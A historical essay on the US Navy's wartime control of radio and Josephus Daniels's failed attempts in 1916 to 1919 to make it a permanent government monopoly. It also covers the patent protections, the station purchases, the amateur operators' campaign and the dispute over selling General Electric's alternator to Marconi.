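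New Brunswick's share of the traffic is less certain. Its 200-kilowatt machine was in regular service for only about two months before the armistice, while three other stations were also operating. It may well have carried most of the transatlantic radio traffic in those weeks. Until July 1918, however, the Navy relied mainly on Tuckerton, which had an arc transmitter built by Federal.

Government operation explains little of the alternator's success. General Electric had been developing the machine for more than a decade, and work on the station's new equipment had begun under Marconi ownership. The Navy did help with reception by giving Alexanderson everything it knew about competing methods of reducing static, some from Marconi's engineers and some from independent inventors. He used that information to replace the antenna wires on poles in his receiving system with wires laid on the ground,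 which made the system much simpler to install. Companies suing each other over patents would probably not have shared such information voluntarily.

The largest stations planned during the war came too late to affect it. The Navy planned a 2,000-kilowatt station at Monroe, North Carolina, but cancelled it after the armistice. A 1,000-kilowatt station near Bordeaux was not ready for testing until 1920. These projects required wartime budgets, but a government could have ordered them without closing anyone else's stations.

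### War orders

The same is true of most of the progress in equipment. The Navy needed more than 10,000 radio sets, and the Army needed field sets for a planned force of about two million men. To keep the two services from bidding against each other, Stanford Hooper, the head of the Navy's radio division, and General George Squier, the Army's chief signal officer, divided up the manufacturers. Army orders got priority at General Electric and Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, and Navy orders got priority at the smaller radio companies.

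Hooper gave each company the work it was best equipped for, usually with at least two suppliers for every item. Assistant Navy Secretary Franklin Roosevelt approved the plan, which meant abandoning competitive bids. Companies had two days to name their prices. If Hooper's division suspected profiteering, it paid cost plus 10 percent instead. American Marconi received another 10 percent to expand its factory at Aldene, New Jersey. When only one company made an item, the Navy told it to give a second company the information needed to make it. A few companies objected but gave in when officials hinted that the government might take over their plants.

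Standard designs made this possible, but the Navy had them before it took over the commercial stations. It began designing its own receivers in 1913 and had standard equipment for each type of naval vessel before 1917. The engineering history, written by the bureau that placed the orders, reports that no ship was delayed for lack of radio equipment. Howeth repeats the claim, but his source is the same history.

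Vacuum tubes improved most. Before the war, de Forest's company had to test and grade every tube individually. By the end of the war, manufacturers were making thousands of identical ones, according to the website United States Early Radio History. Bryant says that a tube's working life rose from 5 hours to more than 5,000. The Army could claim at least as much credit as the Navy, since it had priority with the two big electrical manufacturers.

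The government spent $40.4 million on radio apparatus between 1910 and 1920, and bought 90 percent of it after 1916. Much of the equipment was still in its original crates when officials examined the contracts after the war.

### Protection from patent suits

Nobody could lawfully make the tubes for general sale, so money alone could not have produced them. In September 1916 a court ruled that de Forest's three-electrode tube infringed the Fleming patent, which American Marconi owned. Marconi in turn could not use de Forest's third electrode, so each side needed the other's consent. Whole sets had the same problem. In *The Navy and the Patent Situation*, Howeth (1963) quotes a naval patent expert, Edwin Loftin, who said in 1919 that no company supplying the Navy held enough basic patents to build a complete transmitter or receiver without infringing someone else's.

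Before the war the Navy had left this risk to its suppliers, whose contracts made them responsible for any patent claims. In 1915 American Marconi sued to stop one supplier, Emil Simon, from selling equipment to the Navy, claiming that the equipment infringed its tuning patent. Simon argued that under the 1910 law on government use of patents, a patent owner could sue only the government, and two federal courts agreed. Manufacturers concluded that they were safe from such suits, and new ones entered the business.

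On March 4, 1918, the Supreme Court reversed that decision. This left suppliers liable, and they threatened to stop production. On March 29 Roosevelt, then acting secretary, wrote to de Forest's company accepting, on the government's behalf, certain responsibilities for patent claims. He was ready to send similar letters to other contractors. He also asked Congress to change the law, warning that a court injunction against a supplier could delay vital equipment.

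Congress did so on July 1. From then on, a patent owner could no longer stop anyone from making or using the invention for the government. The owner's only remedy was to sue the United States in the Court of Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation".

This protection depended on government purchasing, not on who operated the stations, so Congress could have granted it while leaving every Marconi station in Marconi's hands. The protection also cost little compared with the equipment. A board of government officials chaired by Loftin reviewed the claims and in 1921 recommended awards of $2.87 million, about 7 percent of what the government had spent on apparatus. American Marconi's share was $1.25 million. The company had first listed 350 patents but cut that to four after learning how the board would judge them.

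But Congress declined to pay the owners their awards and left the claims to the courts. American Marconi's suit over four patents was still before the Court of Claims in 1935 (*Marconi Wireless Telegraph Co. of America v. United States*, 1935) and reached the Supreme Court in 1943.

The 1918 law covered only inventions made or used for the government. A company that had built tube sets for the Navy during the war therefore risked a patent suit if it sold the same set to a private shipowner after the armistice.

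## The Navy's attempts to win a permanent monopoly, 1916 to 1919

The Navy controlled private radio stations under wartime powers, and Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted to make that control permanent. His campaign began several months before the United States entered the war, with a bill to replace the Radio Act of 1912.

### The first Alexander bill

On November 21, 1916, the Department of Commerce held an informal meeting where radio companies and government departments discussed a draft by an interdepartmental committee. Howeth goes through the draft section by section. These were the changes that mattered most to the companies:

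- Government stations could carry paid messages for the public, and the Secretary of Commerce could set the rates that private companies charged.
- The Navy could buy any coastal station whose owner wanted to sell, at a "reasonable valuation".
- The President could close or take over stations whenever he chose, and no longer only in war, public peril or disaster.
- The Secretary of Commerce could refuse to license a new station that would seriously interfere with an existing one.
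- Commercial stations could not use frequencies between 75 and 1,500, presumably in kilohertz, which corresponds to wavelengths of 200 to 4,000 metres, a much wider band than the 1912 Act had reserved for the government.
- The government would license fewer commercial shore stations, and existing ones could not change their equipment.

Edward Nally, American Marconi's general manager, objected that the government would compete with private companies while setting their prices. Nobody would regulate the government's own rates, so it could undercut the companies until they gave up. He also objected that the draft did not specify who would decide whether a valuation was reasonable. Both objections were fair, but his argument that the government should cure interference through research instead of limiting stations and frequencies was less convincing, since a spark transmitter's signal is inherently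 broad.

The Institute of Radio Engineers also opposed the draft. Its president, Arthur Kennelly of Harvard, warned in a letter that peacetime regulation could turn into confiscation. David Sarnoff, who represented the institute and also worked for American Marconi, read the letter aloud.

Joshua Alexander of Missouri, the chairman of the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries, introduced the bill almost unchanged as H.R. 19350. On December 26 Daniels wrote that it aimed to eliminate commercial companies from ship-to-shore radio. He then asked Congress to go further by buying every commercial station in the United States and its main territories within two years and licensing no new ones. The draft had let owners decide whether to sell. After Daniels's letter, the bill was hard to defend as mere regulation.

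Hearings opened on January 11, 1917, with the bill's supporters. The opponents appeared a week later, led by American Marconi. The company's staff magazine, Marconi Service News (1917), printed part of the testimony of its president, John W. Griggs. He said the company needed coastal stations even if they earned little from messages, because shipowners who leased its sets could get spare parts, repairs or a replacement operator at ports where it had a station. Griggs doubted that the Navy could provide this service. He said that the ship business and the factory together made only "a trifling profit", too little to pay a dividend.

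Griggs also said that two naval witnesses had admitted the bill's purpose was to make American Marconi give up its coastal stations. As he described the plan, the Navy would compete with the company for about five years, after which the company would be glad to sell. Griggs opposed the bill, but Daniels's letter supports his summary. He did not object to a government takeover in wartime, and he offered to have every operator at an American station sworn into the reserves. The committee also debated the bill's limit on alien shareholding.

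The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Germany before the hearings ended. Officials had more pressing work, and the committee never sent the bill to the full House. The takeover in April gave the Navy control of the stations without a new law.

### The purchases of 1918

In 1918 the Navy bought much of the private radio system without asking Congress for approval. It started with Federal Telegraph, the California company that made the Navy's high-power arc transmitters.

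Around April 5, a lawyer for British Marconi told Lieutenant Commander George Sweet that the company was about to buy Federal's patents for $1.6 million. Sweet, who was in charge of building the Navy's shore stations, immediately urged Assistant Secretary Franklin Roosevelt and Daniels to offer at least as much. Daniels had a draft contract by April 16, and the parties signed on May 15. The Navy paid $1.6 million for Federal's patents and its stations in California, Oregon, Arizona and Hawaii. Aitken, who pieced the story together from indirect evidence, doubts that the news surprised Sweet. San Francisco newspapers had been reporting a deal between Federal and Marconi since December.

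The Navy was already running Federal's stations and using its patents, and it bought both mainly to keep the patents away from British Marconi. Stanford Hooper of the Navy's radio division later called the purchase "the first step to forestall the British control of the continuous wave". The purchase also gave Daniels permanent ownership of stations he would otherwise have had to return.

The purchase did much less to hold back British Marconi than Hooper implied. Poulsen's basic British patent on the arc had expired in 1914. Cyril Elwell, who had brought the arc to America, had been in Britain since 1913 and had built a 100-kilowatt transmitter for the British navy. Federal's later patents would have helped Marconi build larger arcs sooner, but Marconi could have hired Elwell. The contract also left Federal free to sell transmitters to the Pan-American Telegraph Company, a venture planned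 for South America that never began operating. The two Marconi companies together owned three quarters of it, so their engineers could have learned about Federal's arcs through it.

The deal was also badly handled. Only about $1 million of the price reached Federal's treasury. The board paid a commission of $480,000 to a company controlled by Federal's president, Washington Dodge, and some directors did not know of the connection. In 1921 the Navy gave the patents back without charge and kept only a licence to use them. Federal needed clear title for a contract in China, and by then Marconi was no longer an important competitor in the United States.

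The second purchase began with the radio sets that American Marconi leased to ships. Two wartime agencies, the Shipping Board and the Railroad Administration, now controlled these ships and decided to buy the sets, and the Navy negotiated on their behalf. According to Howeth, naval officials had persuaded the Shipping Board that the war made the purchase necessary, but they also wanted to remove British influence from American radio. American Marconi replied that the government should buy its coastal stations too, because they would be useless without the ships, and the Navy readily agreed.

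On November 30, 1918, nineteen days after the armistice, the Navy bought 45 coastal stations and 330 ship stations for $1.45 million. The Shipping Board contributed $219,200 and the Railroad Administration $141,200, which left the Navy to pay about $1.09 million. The government announced on December 4 that it had bought all but four of American Marconi's stations, according to the Evening Post's *Marconi Wireless* (1918). The four were the company's high-power stations, which Aitken lists as eight sites because each had separate transmitting and receiving sites.

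Griggs had told Congress less than two years earlier that coastal stations were indispensable to the company. In Marconi Service News (1919), Nally told employees that the company no longer needed the stations because it would sell ship sets as well as lease them. He said the price reflected what the stations and sets could earn, and that Daniels had treated the shareholders fairly. If Griggs's account of the profits was accurate, the price was probably generous.

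Nally also hoped that selling the government the coastal stations would satisfy its wish to control domestic wireless, so that it would not seek the high-power stations. Those stations provided transoceanic service, which he called "by far the most important part" of the business.

The two purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111, according to the New York Herald, and left only 16 commercial shore stations outside the Navy's ownership. But the Navy still had no legal monopoly. Once the wartime restrictions ended, American Marconi could build new coastal stations and lease sets to ships again. Daniels needed a law to prevent this. Aitken thinks Daniels's fallback, if Congress refused, was to keep the stations he had bought and ask only for the money to run them each year.

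### The second bill

By November 25, five days before the Marconi purchase, the House committee had scheduled hearings on a new bill. The bill would have the government buy and run all commercial shore stations, according to the press report *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*. Daniels bought most of these stations shortly before Congress was due to consider whether the government should own them.

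The House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries heard witnesses on the bill, H.R. 13159, on December 12, 13, 17, 18 and 19, according to the catalogue entry for *Government Control of Radio Communication* (1918). Naval officials argued that a near-monopoly would help the government carry out international agreements and protect messages to the fleet from interference. Daniels described the system the Navy had built during the war, praised the Navy's foresight in buying the Federal and Marconi stations, and asked for a law to keep them under naval control.

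The purchases dominated the discussion that followed. Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania told Daniels that after the committee had refused to approve such purchases, "you utilized the government's money to purchase this wireless apparatus", and accused him of forcing a monopoly on the government without the consent of Congress. "Refused" was too strong, since the break with Germany had interrupted the first bill, but Edmonds was right that Congress had never approved the purchases. They gave even members open to government ownership a reason to vote against Daniels.

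The Navy offered the amateurs an amendment that satisfied many of them, but American Marconi and its allies kept opposing the bill. According to *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*, the only witness to support it on the last day was Frederick Phelan, a student of electrophysics from New Jersey. He said government ownership would encourage invention and treat inventors more fairly. The patent disputes over the vacuum tube partly supported his argument, though the government had bypassed them during the war without owning the stations.

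### Interference and ownership

Daniels had set out the Navy's main argument most fully in his unsent letter to Wilson of March 30, 1917. He wrote that a radio signal spreads in all directions, that an area has room for only a limited number of communications at once, and that nobody can own part of the medium. He argued that nobody could therefore use radio successfully unless someone controlled transmission. Daniels concluded that this control had to be absolute and that only the government could maintain it, which made radio "a natural Government monopoly".

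Daniels was right about the problem. Aitken compares the radio spectrum to common land, which can become useless to everyone if too many people use it freely. But governments can ration the spectrum by allocating frequencies, the remedy Aitken describes, without owning any stations. A licence to use a particular frequency also gives its holder something close to the title that Daniels thought impossible.

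Daniels had a better case in 1917 than he would have today, because many stations still used spark transmitters. During the war the Navy limited interference around New York by running its coastal stations there from one control room. But the government could also have reduced the problem by regulating equipment. The 1916 draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce set the permitted damping of a transmitter, and governments later banned spark transmitters.

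In his letter, Daniels himself allowed exceptions to absolute control for private stations needed for developing radio, for training operators or for certain emergencies. If those stations could operate safely under government rules, it is not clear why commercial stations could not.

American Marconi's answer to the interference problem was much less credible. In the January 1919 issue of Marconi Service News, Nally announced that the company's chief engineer, Roy Weagant, had invented a receiving system that eliminated interference, even from nearby stations. Governments went on rationing frequencies, which they would hardly have needed to do if the claim had been true.

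The case for a single owner was strongest for coastal stations, which were numerous, used similar wavelengths and often duplicated each other. By Aitken's count, the Navy closed about 28 of 67 private coastal stations as redundant in April 1917. Aitken thinks Daniels might have succeeded if he had asked only for control of the coastal system.

But Daniels wanted all the stations, especially the high-power ones, which were easier to keep from interfering with each other because they were few and used very long waves. He was concerned that foreign-controlled companies would own "a military instrument within our borders". Private American ownership would have addressed that concern as well as Navy ownership. Hooper later said of the transoceanic business that "there wasn't any excuse for the government owning it".

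In a statement for Congress also dated March 30, 1917, Daniels argued that the government needed to own the stations before a war began, and that the power to take them over at its outbreak was insufficient (Daniels, 1917, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*). A week later, Wilson used that power to give the Navy control of every station it needed. The Navy then had to train thousands of operators, but most of that training was needed because of the size of the war.

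### Defeat in committee

Howeth and Aitken both say the committee voted unanimously on January 16, 1919, to table the bill, which meant setting it aside without a vote in the full House. Some accounts put the vote in mid-December 1918, but they are almost certainly wrong. According to the newspaper report of the last hearing, on December 19, the committee put off its decision until after the Christmas recess.

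Howeth attributes much of the defeat to the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans, who favoured private industry, won both houses of Congress. This is only part of the explanation, because the new Congress did not take office until March 1919 and the committee that tabled the bill belonged to the old one. Alexander, a Democrat, still chaired the committee, and its vote was unanimous, so members of Daniels's own party rejected the bill too. The elections probably mattered because Daniels would have to start again in a Republican Congress if both houses did not pass the bill by early March.

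Aitken doubts that the bill would have passed even if the Democrats had won. The government had also run the telegraph system during the war, and the experience left few people in either party wanting the government to own communications. Resentment over the purchases lasted beyond the vote, and in 1919 Daniels faced threats of impeachment over the $1.45 million purchase of the Marconi stations. Aitken thinks the Federal deal, which used diverted money, left Daniels far more vulnerable, but it caused no comparable outrage in Congress.

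After the defeat, according to Howeth, every naval official except Daniels came to support a strong private company under American control. Some had never shared Daniels's aim of government ownership, including Admiral William Bullard, who became director of naval communications around this time.

### The return of the stations

On July 11, 1919, Wilson approved the return of the stations to their owners on March 1, 1920. Daniels kept asking for a monopoly. On July 19 he sent Congress a bill to let naval stations carry commercial messages. On July 24 he sent much broader recommendations, which would have given the Navy a monopoly of both ship-to-shore and transoceanic radio.

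The second letter also included proposals that did not depend on a monopoly. Daniels asked Congress to let the President reserve bands of wavelengths for ships, aircraft and transoceanic service. Such frequency allocation could have dealt with much of the interference even if stations were privately owned. He also wanted the Navy to help American companies sell equipment and build stations abroad, and to let them use government-owned patents in exchange for patent rights or other payment.

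Congress took no action on the July 24 letter, but it had a practical reason to consider the earlier one. The Navy now owned most of the coastal stations, so many ships would have had no commercial service if the Navy could not carry their messages. The same House committee considered the question in September, in *Authorizing Use of Radio Stations Under Control of Navy Department* (1919), and again in October. In June 1920 Congress allowed naval stations to carry private messages for two years, but only in places without adequate commercial service. It extended the permission twice and made it permanent in 1927.

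Daniels still opposed competition. In his last annual report, for fiscal year 1920, he wrote that the government should either control radio exclusively or make it a private monopoly.

The July 1919 order returned only stations the companies still owned. The Navy kept the ones it had bought from Federal and American Marconi. American Marconi was due to get back its high-power stations, including New Brunswick, the site of General Electric's big alternator.

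## Amateur operators and the monopoly bills, 1917 to 1919

Daniels's bills also threatened the amateurs, most of them boys and young men who built their own sets. In 1914 a typical home station had a spark coil or transformer, a crystal detector and a long wire strung as high as its owner could manage. A one-kilowatt set usually reached 20 or 30 miles. Ranges grew after word spread in early 1915 of the regenerative receiver, which Edwin Armstrong had invented as a student at Columbia University. The receiver strengthened weak signals by feeding part of a vacuum tube's output back into the tube's input. By 1917 amateurs regularly communicated over hundreds of miles.

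Estimates of the number of amateurs differ enormously. *Fifty Years of ARRL* (ARRL, 1965) puts it at over 6,000 when the United States entered the war, which is probably close to the number with licences. Hugo Gernsback, publisher of the magazine *Electrical Experimenter*, claimed more than 300,000. Unlicensed amateurs explain part of the gap, since nobody needed a licence to listen and many boys with small spark coils transmitted without one. But 300,000 is hard to believe, because when Gernsback wrote to amateurs across the country in the winter of 1918, he mailed about 50,000 letters. He had also run a radio supply house, so he had a commercial reason to make the hobby look large.

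### The league and its rivals

Hiram Percy Maxim, an engineer known for inventing a firearm silencer, founded the American Radio Relay League (ARRL) in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1914 with a young amateur named Clarence Tuska. That spring Maxim had tried to buy a vacuum tube from an amateur in Springfield, Massachusetts, 30 miles away, but could not get a signal through, so he asked an amateur in a town between Hartford and Springfield to relay the message.

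The league organised relays like this across the country. It appointed only competent operators to run relay stations, and persuaded the Department of Commerce to let selected inland stations use a wavelength of 425 metres, well above the 200-metre amateur limit. In February 1917 its members sent a message from the East Coast to the West Coast and received an answer in 80 minutes. The league then had about 4,000 members. Maxim and Tuska published its magazine, *QST*, at their own expense.

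The National Amateur Wireless Association worked through *The Wireless Age*, which American Marconi published. Gernsback's Radio League of America charged no dues and recruited through *Electrical Experimenter*. The three groups sometimes cooperated, as in February 1916, when they helped relay an army colonel's message to President Wilson and the state governors. They also competed, and Gernsback's magazine refused to carry an advertisement for *QST*.

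Howeth (1963) reports in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* that every amateur association except the ARRL opposed the first Alexander bill in January 1917, and that the ARRL's vigorous support surprised the others. The league's own history omits this episode.

Howeth does not explain the league's position, but the league had several likely reasons for it. Maxim had been trying to win the Navy's confidence since late 1915, when he offered it the league's services. In October 1916 the league ran a test to show the Navy that amateurs could relay messages at short notice. Unlicensed boys with spark coils were also interfering with the league's relay stations, so stricter regulation may have appealed to the league. The bill was aimed mainly at commercial stations, which the league had little reason to protect.

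On April 9, 1917, three days after the declaration of war, a new House bill, the Padgett bill, proposed to give the Navy control of all radio, including amateur stations. Maxim went to Washington and persuaded its sponsors to exempt amateurs once the government let them reopen. *The Wireless Age* fought the whole bill, which died in committee, but the ARRL was willing to let the Navy have commercial radio if it left amateurs alone. Gernsback took a similar view, writing as late as February 1919 that if the law had to change, he favoured the Padgett bill because it would restore amateurs' prewar privileges.

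### The wartime ban

Every licensed amateur received the closing order of April 1917 in a letter signed by a naval officer. Amateurs had to return a form confirming that they had complied, and anyone who failed to return it promptly would face "a rigid investigation".

Enforcement was uneven. In Baltimore the local radio club helped seal more than 235 stations, some of them while the owners were away. Sheriff's deputies and police in and around Buffalo, New York, had closed over 300 by mid-April, and the city set up a listening station to find any still operating. But the Baltimore club reported that nobody had yet closed any stations in Washington and that some in Philadelphia were still on the air. These details come from *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history signed with the amateur call sign W2PA.

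The Navy interpreted the ban strictly. *QST* suggested that amateurs could still test their transmitters with a "phantom antenna", a circuit that absorbs the power instead of radiating it. A naval officer replied in July that all the usual amateur experiments had to stop, and the magazine withheld an article on the subject. Some local officials and neighbours went further than the Navy. White cites a newspaper report that the city manager of San Jose, California, called it treason to possess a wireless station. In Philadelphia, police and the Secret Service investigated an amateur named James Nassau after a neighbour reported suspicious noises. They found a hand key and a buzzer, which he used to practise Morse code with friends.

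Just before the declaration of war, *War and the Radio Amateur* (Gernsback, 1917) had argued against closing the stations, on the grounds that a spy could avoid detection by transmitting from a moving car and that thousands of amateurs listening every night could help to catch him. This was a reasonable argument for letting amateurs keep their receivers, but not for letting them transmit, because their signals would have made a spy's harder to pick out.

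The Navy wanted the amateur operators more than it wanted their stations. Soon after the closing order, an officer at the New York Navy Yard told Maxim that the Navy needed 500 operators at once. The league found them within ten days and then recruited another 2,000 volunteers.

The ARRL estimates that between 3,500 and 4,000 amateurs served during the war, though nobody fully tabulated the records. The figure covers the Army as well as the Navy, so the number who became naval operators is uncertain. Amateurs were valuable because they needed little training. Tuska, who ran a radio school for the Army's Air Service, said an amateur could be ready in as few as 100 hours, while a man without experience took 15 or 16 weeks.

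### The campaign against the 1918 bill

H.R. 13159, the monopoly bill that the House committee considered in December 1918, did not mention amateurs. Congressman Saunders pointed this out at the hearings while questioning Lieutenant J. S. Cooper, a naval reserve officer and former amateur. Electrical Experimenter (1919) printed their exchange. Cooper thought the government could have licensed amateurs under the bill as "experimental stations", but Saunders doubted that the phrase covered someone working alone at home. Under the original text, an amateur's right to transmit would have depended on how officials interpreted that phrase.

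The ARRL was poorly prepared to fight the bill. All its memberships had lapsed during the war, *QST* had stopped publication in September 1917, and by February 1919 the treasury held $33. Its board nevertheless met on November 30, 1918, and sent Maxim to testify. He submitted a detailed brief against the bill. The league objected to the bill's threat to amateur radio but did not contest naval ownership of commercial stations. Clubs from Pennsylvania, Indiana, New Jersey and Baltimore also sent representatives, and Joseph Heinrich, a thirteen-year-old from Washington, pleaded with the committee to defeat the bill.

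The league also mailed blue cards asking people to write to Congress. Because so many amateurs were still in uniform, it addressed each card to "any member of the family of" a person who had held a licence when the war began. Congress received thousands of letters, including some from mothers whose sons had died in the war and who asked it to preserve the hobby for other people's sons.

Gernsback ran a separate campaign with his 50,000 letters. He compared the bill's supporters to the defeated enemy. In February 1919 his magazine published a cartoon of an amateur station under Prussian-style rules, with a notice forbidding the owner to operate between 4 p.m. and 8 a.m.

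Gernsback claimed that nobody else had attempted a nationwide campaign, but the blue cards disprove this. An article on United States Early Radio History shows that he had also taken credit for the clause on amateurs in an earlier Alexander bill, in 1912. His account of his own influence is not fully reliable, but the letters were real and the Navy responded to them.

### Todd's amendment

Howeth credits the Navy's amendment to Captain David Todd, the Director of Naval Communications. Cooper told the committee that he had compiled it from written proposals and discussed it with Todd and Stanford Hooper of the Navy's radio division. A different Senate amendment, under Senator Watson's name, was in print by December 11, the day before the House hearings opened. Both versions explicitly recognised amateurs, but on different terms.

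| | Radio Act of 1912 | Navy amendment, as Cooper described it | Watson's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 200 metres or less | 150 to 250 metres | 150 to 225 metres |
| Power | 1 kilowatt, or half that near a naval or military station | Up to 1 kilowatt, but the government could set a limit of half a kilowatt within 100 miles of the coast and a quarter near its receiving stations | The government could set a limit of half a kilowatt, or a quarter within 150 miles of a coast, measured at the antenna |
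| Morse speed needed to transmit | About 5 words a minute | 15 words a minute | 10 words a minute |
| Listening | No licence | No operator's licence | The government could require a licence |
| Age | No limit | No limit mentioned | The government could bar anyone under 15 from transmitting |

Cooper presented the Navy as friendly to amateurs. He said that former amateurs were the most efficient of his new men, and that he had recently put two of them on the ship carrying Wilson to Europe. But he also told the committee that "the amateur has no right to exist" without advancing the technology or serving the community.

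Gernsback, going by Watson's version, called the matter a "questionable victory". He welcomed the longer wavelengths and even the age limit, because he thought younger boys had caused most of the trouble before the war. He objected to licences for listening, which would also have affected the thousands of jewellers who set their clocks by the Navy's time signals. He objected most to a clause that let the government forbid transmission at certain times of the day or night. The Navy could have used it to silence amateurs every evening, when most of them were free to operate.

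The amendment also weakened Daniels's case for a monopoly, because he had argued that only government ownership could prevent interference. Saunders asked Cooper whether amateurs who obeyed their licences would interfere with government or commercial stations. Cooper answered that the limits on power and wavelength should prevent it if the government inspected amateur stations properly, though he warned that the fleet and aircraft were starting to use very short waves, which might cause conflicts later. If rules and inspection could control thousands of teenagers with home-made transmitters, they could presumably control a few commercial companies too.

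### The amateurs' share in the bill's defeat

Amateur radio histories mostly credit the letters for the bill's defeat. *The Wayback Machine*, an online history, describes the blue-card appeal and concludes, "It worked." The ARRL calls the appeal the most effective gesture that amateur radio had ever made. Howeth credits American Marconi, its allies in the National Amateur Wireless Association and the Republican election victory. He writes that Todd's amendment had by then largely appeased the amateurs.

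Howeth probably exaggerates how satisfied the amateurs were, since Gernsback still opposed the bill after reading Watson's amendment. But Howeth's account of the bill's defeat is more convincing. If the treatment of amateurs had been the main obstacle, the committee could have amended that part and approved the rest, but it unanimously set the whole bill aside. The sharpest attack on Daniels at the hearings was over his purchase of the Marconi stations without the consent of Congress, which had nothing to do with amateurs. And the ARRL, which claims the victory, had been prepared to accept a naval monopoly of commercial radio.

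The amateurs did achieve their own aim. The bill had made no provision for them, but within weeks, before the committee heard its first witness, there were proposals to protect them. They probably also helped the wider opposition. American Marconi had the most money at stake, but many officials regarded it as a British company, so it was unlikely to attract much sympathy. Young men who had just served in the war, and their parents, were much harder for a congressman to ignore.

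Amateurs and Marconi had already jointly opposed several radio bills between 1906 and 1911, including one for a government monopoly. According to the ARRL's history, the company probably did not act out of love for amateurs. In 1918 the two groups were hard to separate, because the National Amateur Wireless Association spoke for amateurs through a Marconi magazine.

### Back on the air

The Navy let amateurs listen again on April 15, 1919. The ARRL's history gives April 12, but that was the date of the announcement. *Amateur Radio Restored* (Gernsback, 1919) reprints the official notice, which gives the later date. The notice also allowed schools, jewellers and radio manufacturers to use receivers, but it excluded stations that regularly received commercial traffic. Transmitting would have to wait until the President proclaimed peace.

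Canada let its amateurs transmit from May 1. Americans expected permission on August 1, but the Navy postponed it. Daniels was in Hawaii, and Assistant Secretary Franklin Roosevelt told the league he did not know why. The league suspected that Daniels wanted a new radio law before his wartime powers expired. He had sent Congress his latest monopoly proposals on July 24, which is consistent with that suspicion, but there is no direct evidence for it.

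The league turned to William Greene of Massachusetts, who had opposed the 1918 bill and now chaired the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries. Greene introduced a resolution asking the Navy to explain the delay. After a month without an answer, he introduced a joint resolution directing Daniels to lift the ban. Daniels relented on September 26, and amateurs could transmit again from October 1.

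The league announced in a circular that "the job is done, and the A.R.R.L did it". Its later history says that Congress ordered the Navy to act. This is doubtful, because Daniels gave way within weeks of the joint resolution's introduction, and it would have needed the approval of both houses and normally the President's signature. Even so, the episode is better evidence of the amateurs' influence than the defeat of the monopoly bill, because American Marconi had no obvious stake in this result and the amateurs had found a committee chairman willing to press their case.

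Most amateurs could not resume operating immediately because all prewar amateur licences had expired. The Department of Commerce had also doubled the required Morse code speed to 10 words a minute. Amateurs with a current commercial licence could operate under that, according to *October 1, 1919* (2019). To avoid a backlog, the department planned to let others start as soon as they had applied for a station licence. The commercial companies had to wait another five months, until March 1, 1920, to get their stations back.

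## How the Navy stopped the alternator sale, 1919

American Marconi expected to get its high-power stations back after the war, but it had no modern transmitters for them. The best transmitter the Marconi companies could build themselves was a prewar spark design that most engineers considered obsolete, and the Navy had bought Federal's arc patents to keep the British from acquiring them. The remaining option was General Electric's Alexanderson alternator. Talks with General Electric resumed at the end of February 1919, and by late March the two Marconi companies were ready to order at least 24 machines of 200 kilowatts each, 14 for American Marconi and the rest for its British parent.

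### The Marconi offer

Howeth puts the price at $3,048,000, or $127,000 a machine. Aitken's *An American Radio Company*, a chapter of *The Continuous Wave* that draws on General Electric's internal papers, gives $125,000 a machine, or $3 million in all. The difference hardly matters, because the two sides had more or less agreed on the price and disagreed about royalties. General Electric wanted 7.5 percent of the gross revenue from each transmitter, then lowered its demand to 5 percent. Edward Nally of American Marconi refused and offered $1 million in cash instead.

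The $1 million offer was nearly twice the $550,000 that one General Electric manager said the company had spent developing the alternator, though Howeth puts the spending at over $1 million. But Ernst Alexanderson, the machine's designer, expected each alternator to earn at least $300,000 a year. By his figures, a 5 percent royalty on all of them would bring in about $370,000 a year, so the offer would replace less than three years of royalties. Nally expected much lower revenue, so his offer looked more generous to him than to Alexanderson.

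General Electric also wanted royalties because it did not trust Marconi to use the alternators. H. M. Hobart, one of its consulting engineers, had returned from London in January 1918 after talking to more than a dozen British wireless experts. He reported that Marconi bought up enterprising competitors and then stopped developing their systems. Royalties would entitle General Electric to a share of the revenue, giving it grounds to complain if Marconi let the alternators sit idle. Aitken thinks this is probably why Marconi's negotiators disliked royalties so much.

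By 1919 General Electric would not grant Marconi exclusive use of the alternator. Inquiries had come in from Italy, France, Sweden and Australia, and the company no longer wanted to depend on one buyer. Howeth describes the talks as being about exclusive use, and Marconi did ask for it; a loose agreement of 1915 had pointed toward it. Even without exclusive rights, an order for 24 machines would have had almost the same effect for a while, because anyone else would have had to wait about two years. General Electric expected to ship the first machine in eight months, the second by the end of a year, and then two a month.

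General Electric had little time to sell the alternator because its own laboratory was working on vacuum tubes powerful enough to replace it. Aitken estimates that the company had two or three years, at most, to find buyers. In October 1922 RCA successfully tested a tube transmitter on its regular circuits to Britain and Germany. The market for the alternator was also small. General Electric eventually built only twenty of the 200-kilowatt machines, fewer than Marconi had wanted to order at once.

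It is hard to judge how close the two sides were to a deal. On March 31 Edmund Edwards, who sold General Electric's radio equipment, recommended approaching the telegraph companies instead, and a few days later Alexanderson wrote that he would rather Marconi used some other system. Aitken concludes that accounts of a contract about to be signed are "wide of the mark". But in his epilogue he says that the parties could have handled everything that remained, and this seems more likely. Nally had by then proposed a very low royalty of his own. Edwards drafted a counteroffer, which Marconi never saw, that started at 1 percent of the first $100,000 a transmitter earned each year and reached 5 percent only on the fifth $100,000. If the rate rose one point at a time, the royalty on a transmitter earning $300,000 a year would have been $6,000, instead of $15,000 at a flat 5 percent.

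### Hooper's fears

Stanford Hooper, the head of the Navy's radio division, explained his objection to the sale in Radio Broadcast (1922). He thought British Marconi could shut out competitors even without exclusive rights. If it got the first machines from the factory and had time to install them, he argued, no other company could catch up, and American businessmen would not invest in a competitor.

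This fear was reasonable because long-distance radio had a limited number of usable wavelengths. Alexanderson thought there was room for only twelve first-class stations between 10,000 and 20,000 metres unless antennas and receivers improved a great deal. RCA later put two alternators in each station, and at that rate 24 machines would have equipped twelve stations. Once a station had a wavelength and an agreement to exchange traffic with a partner abroad, it would have been very hard for a latecomer to displace it.

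Hooper exaggerated the danger in other ways. Arcs and European alternators could also send signals across an ocean, and the Navy controlled the American arc patents. Marconi was also weaker than it looked. Aitken calls its system of companies "largely a paper tiger" in 1919, because the companies had fallen behind in transmitters and had poor relations with the British government. When Britain built the first two stations of its imperial radio chain, it chose arcs designed by Cyril Elwell, who had once run Federal's business.

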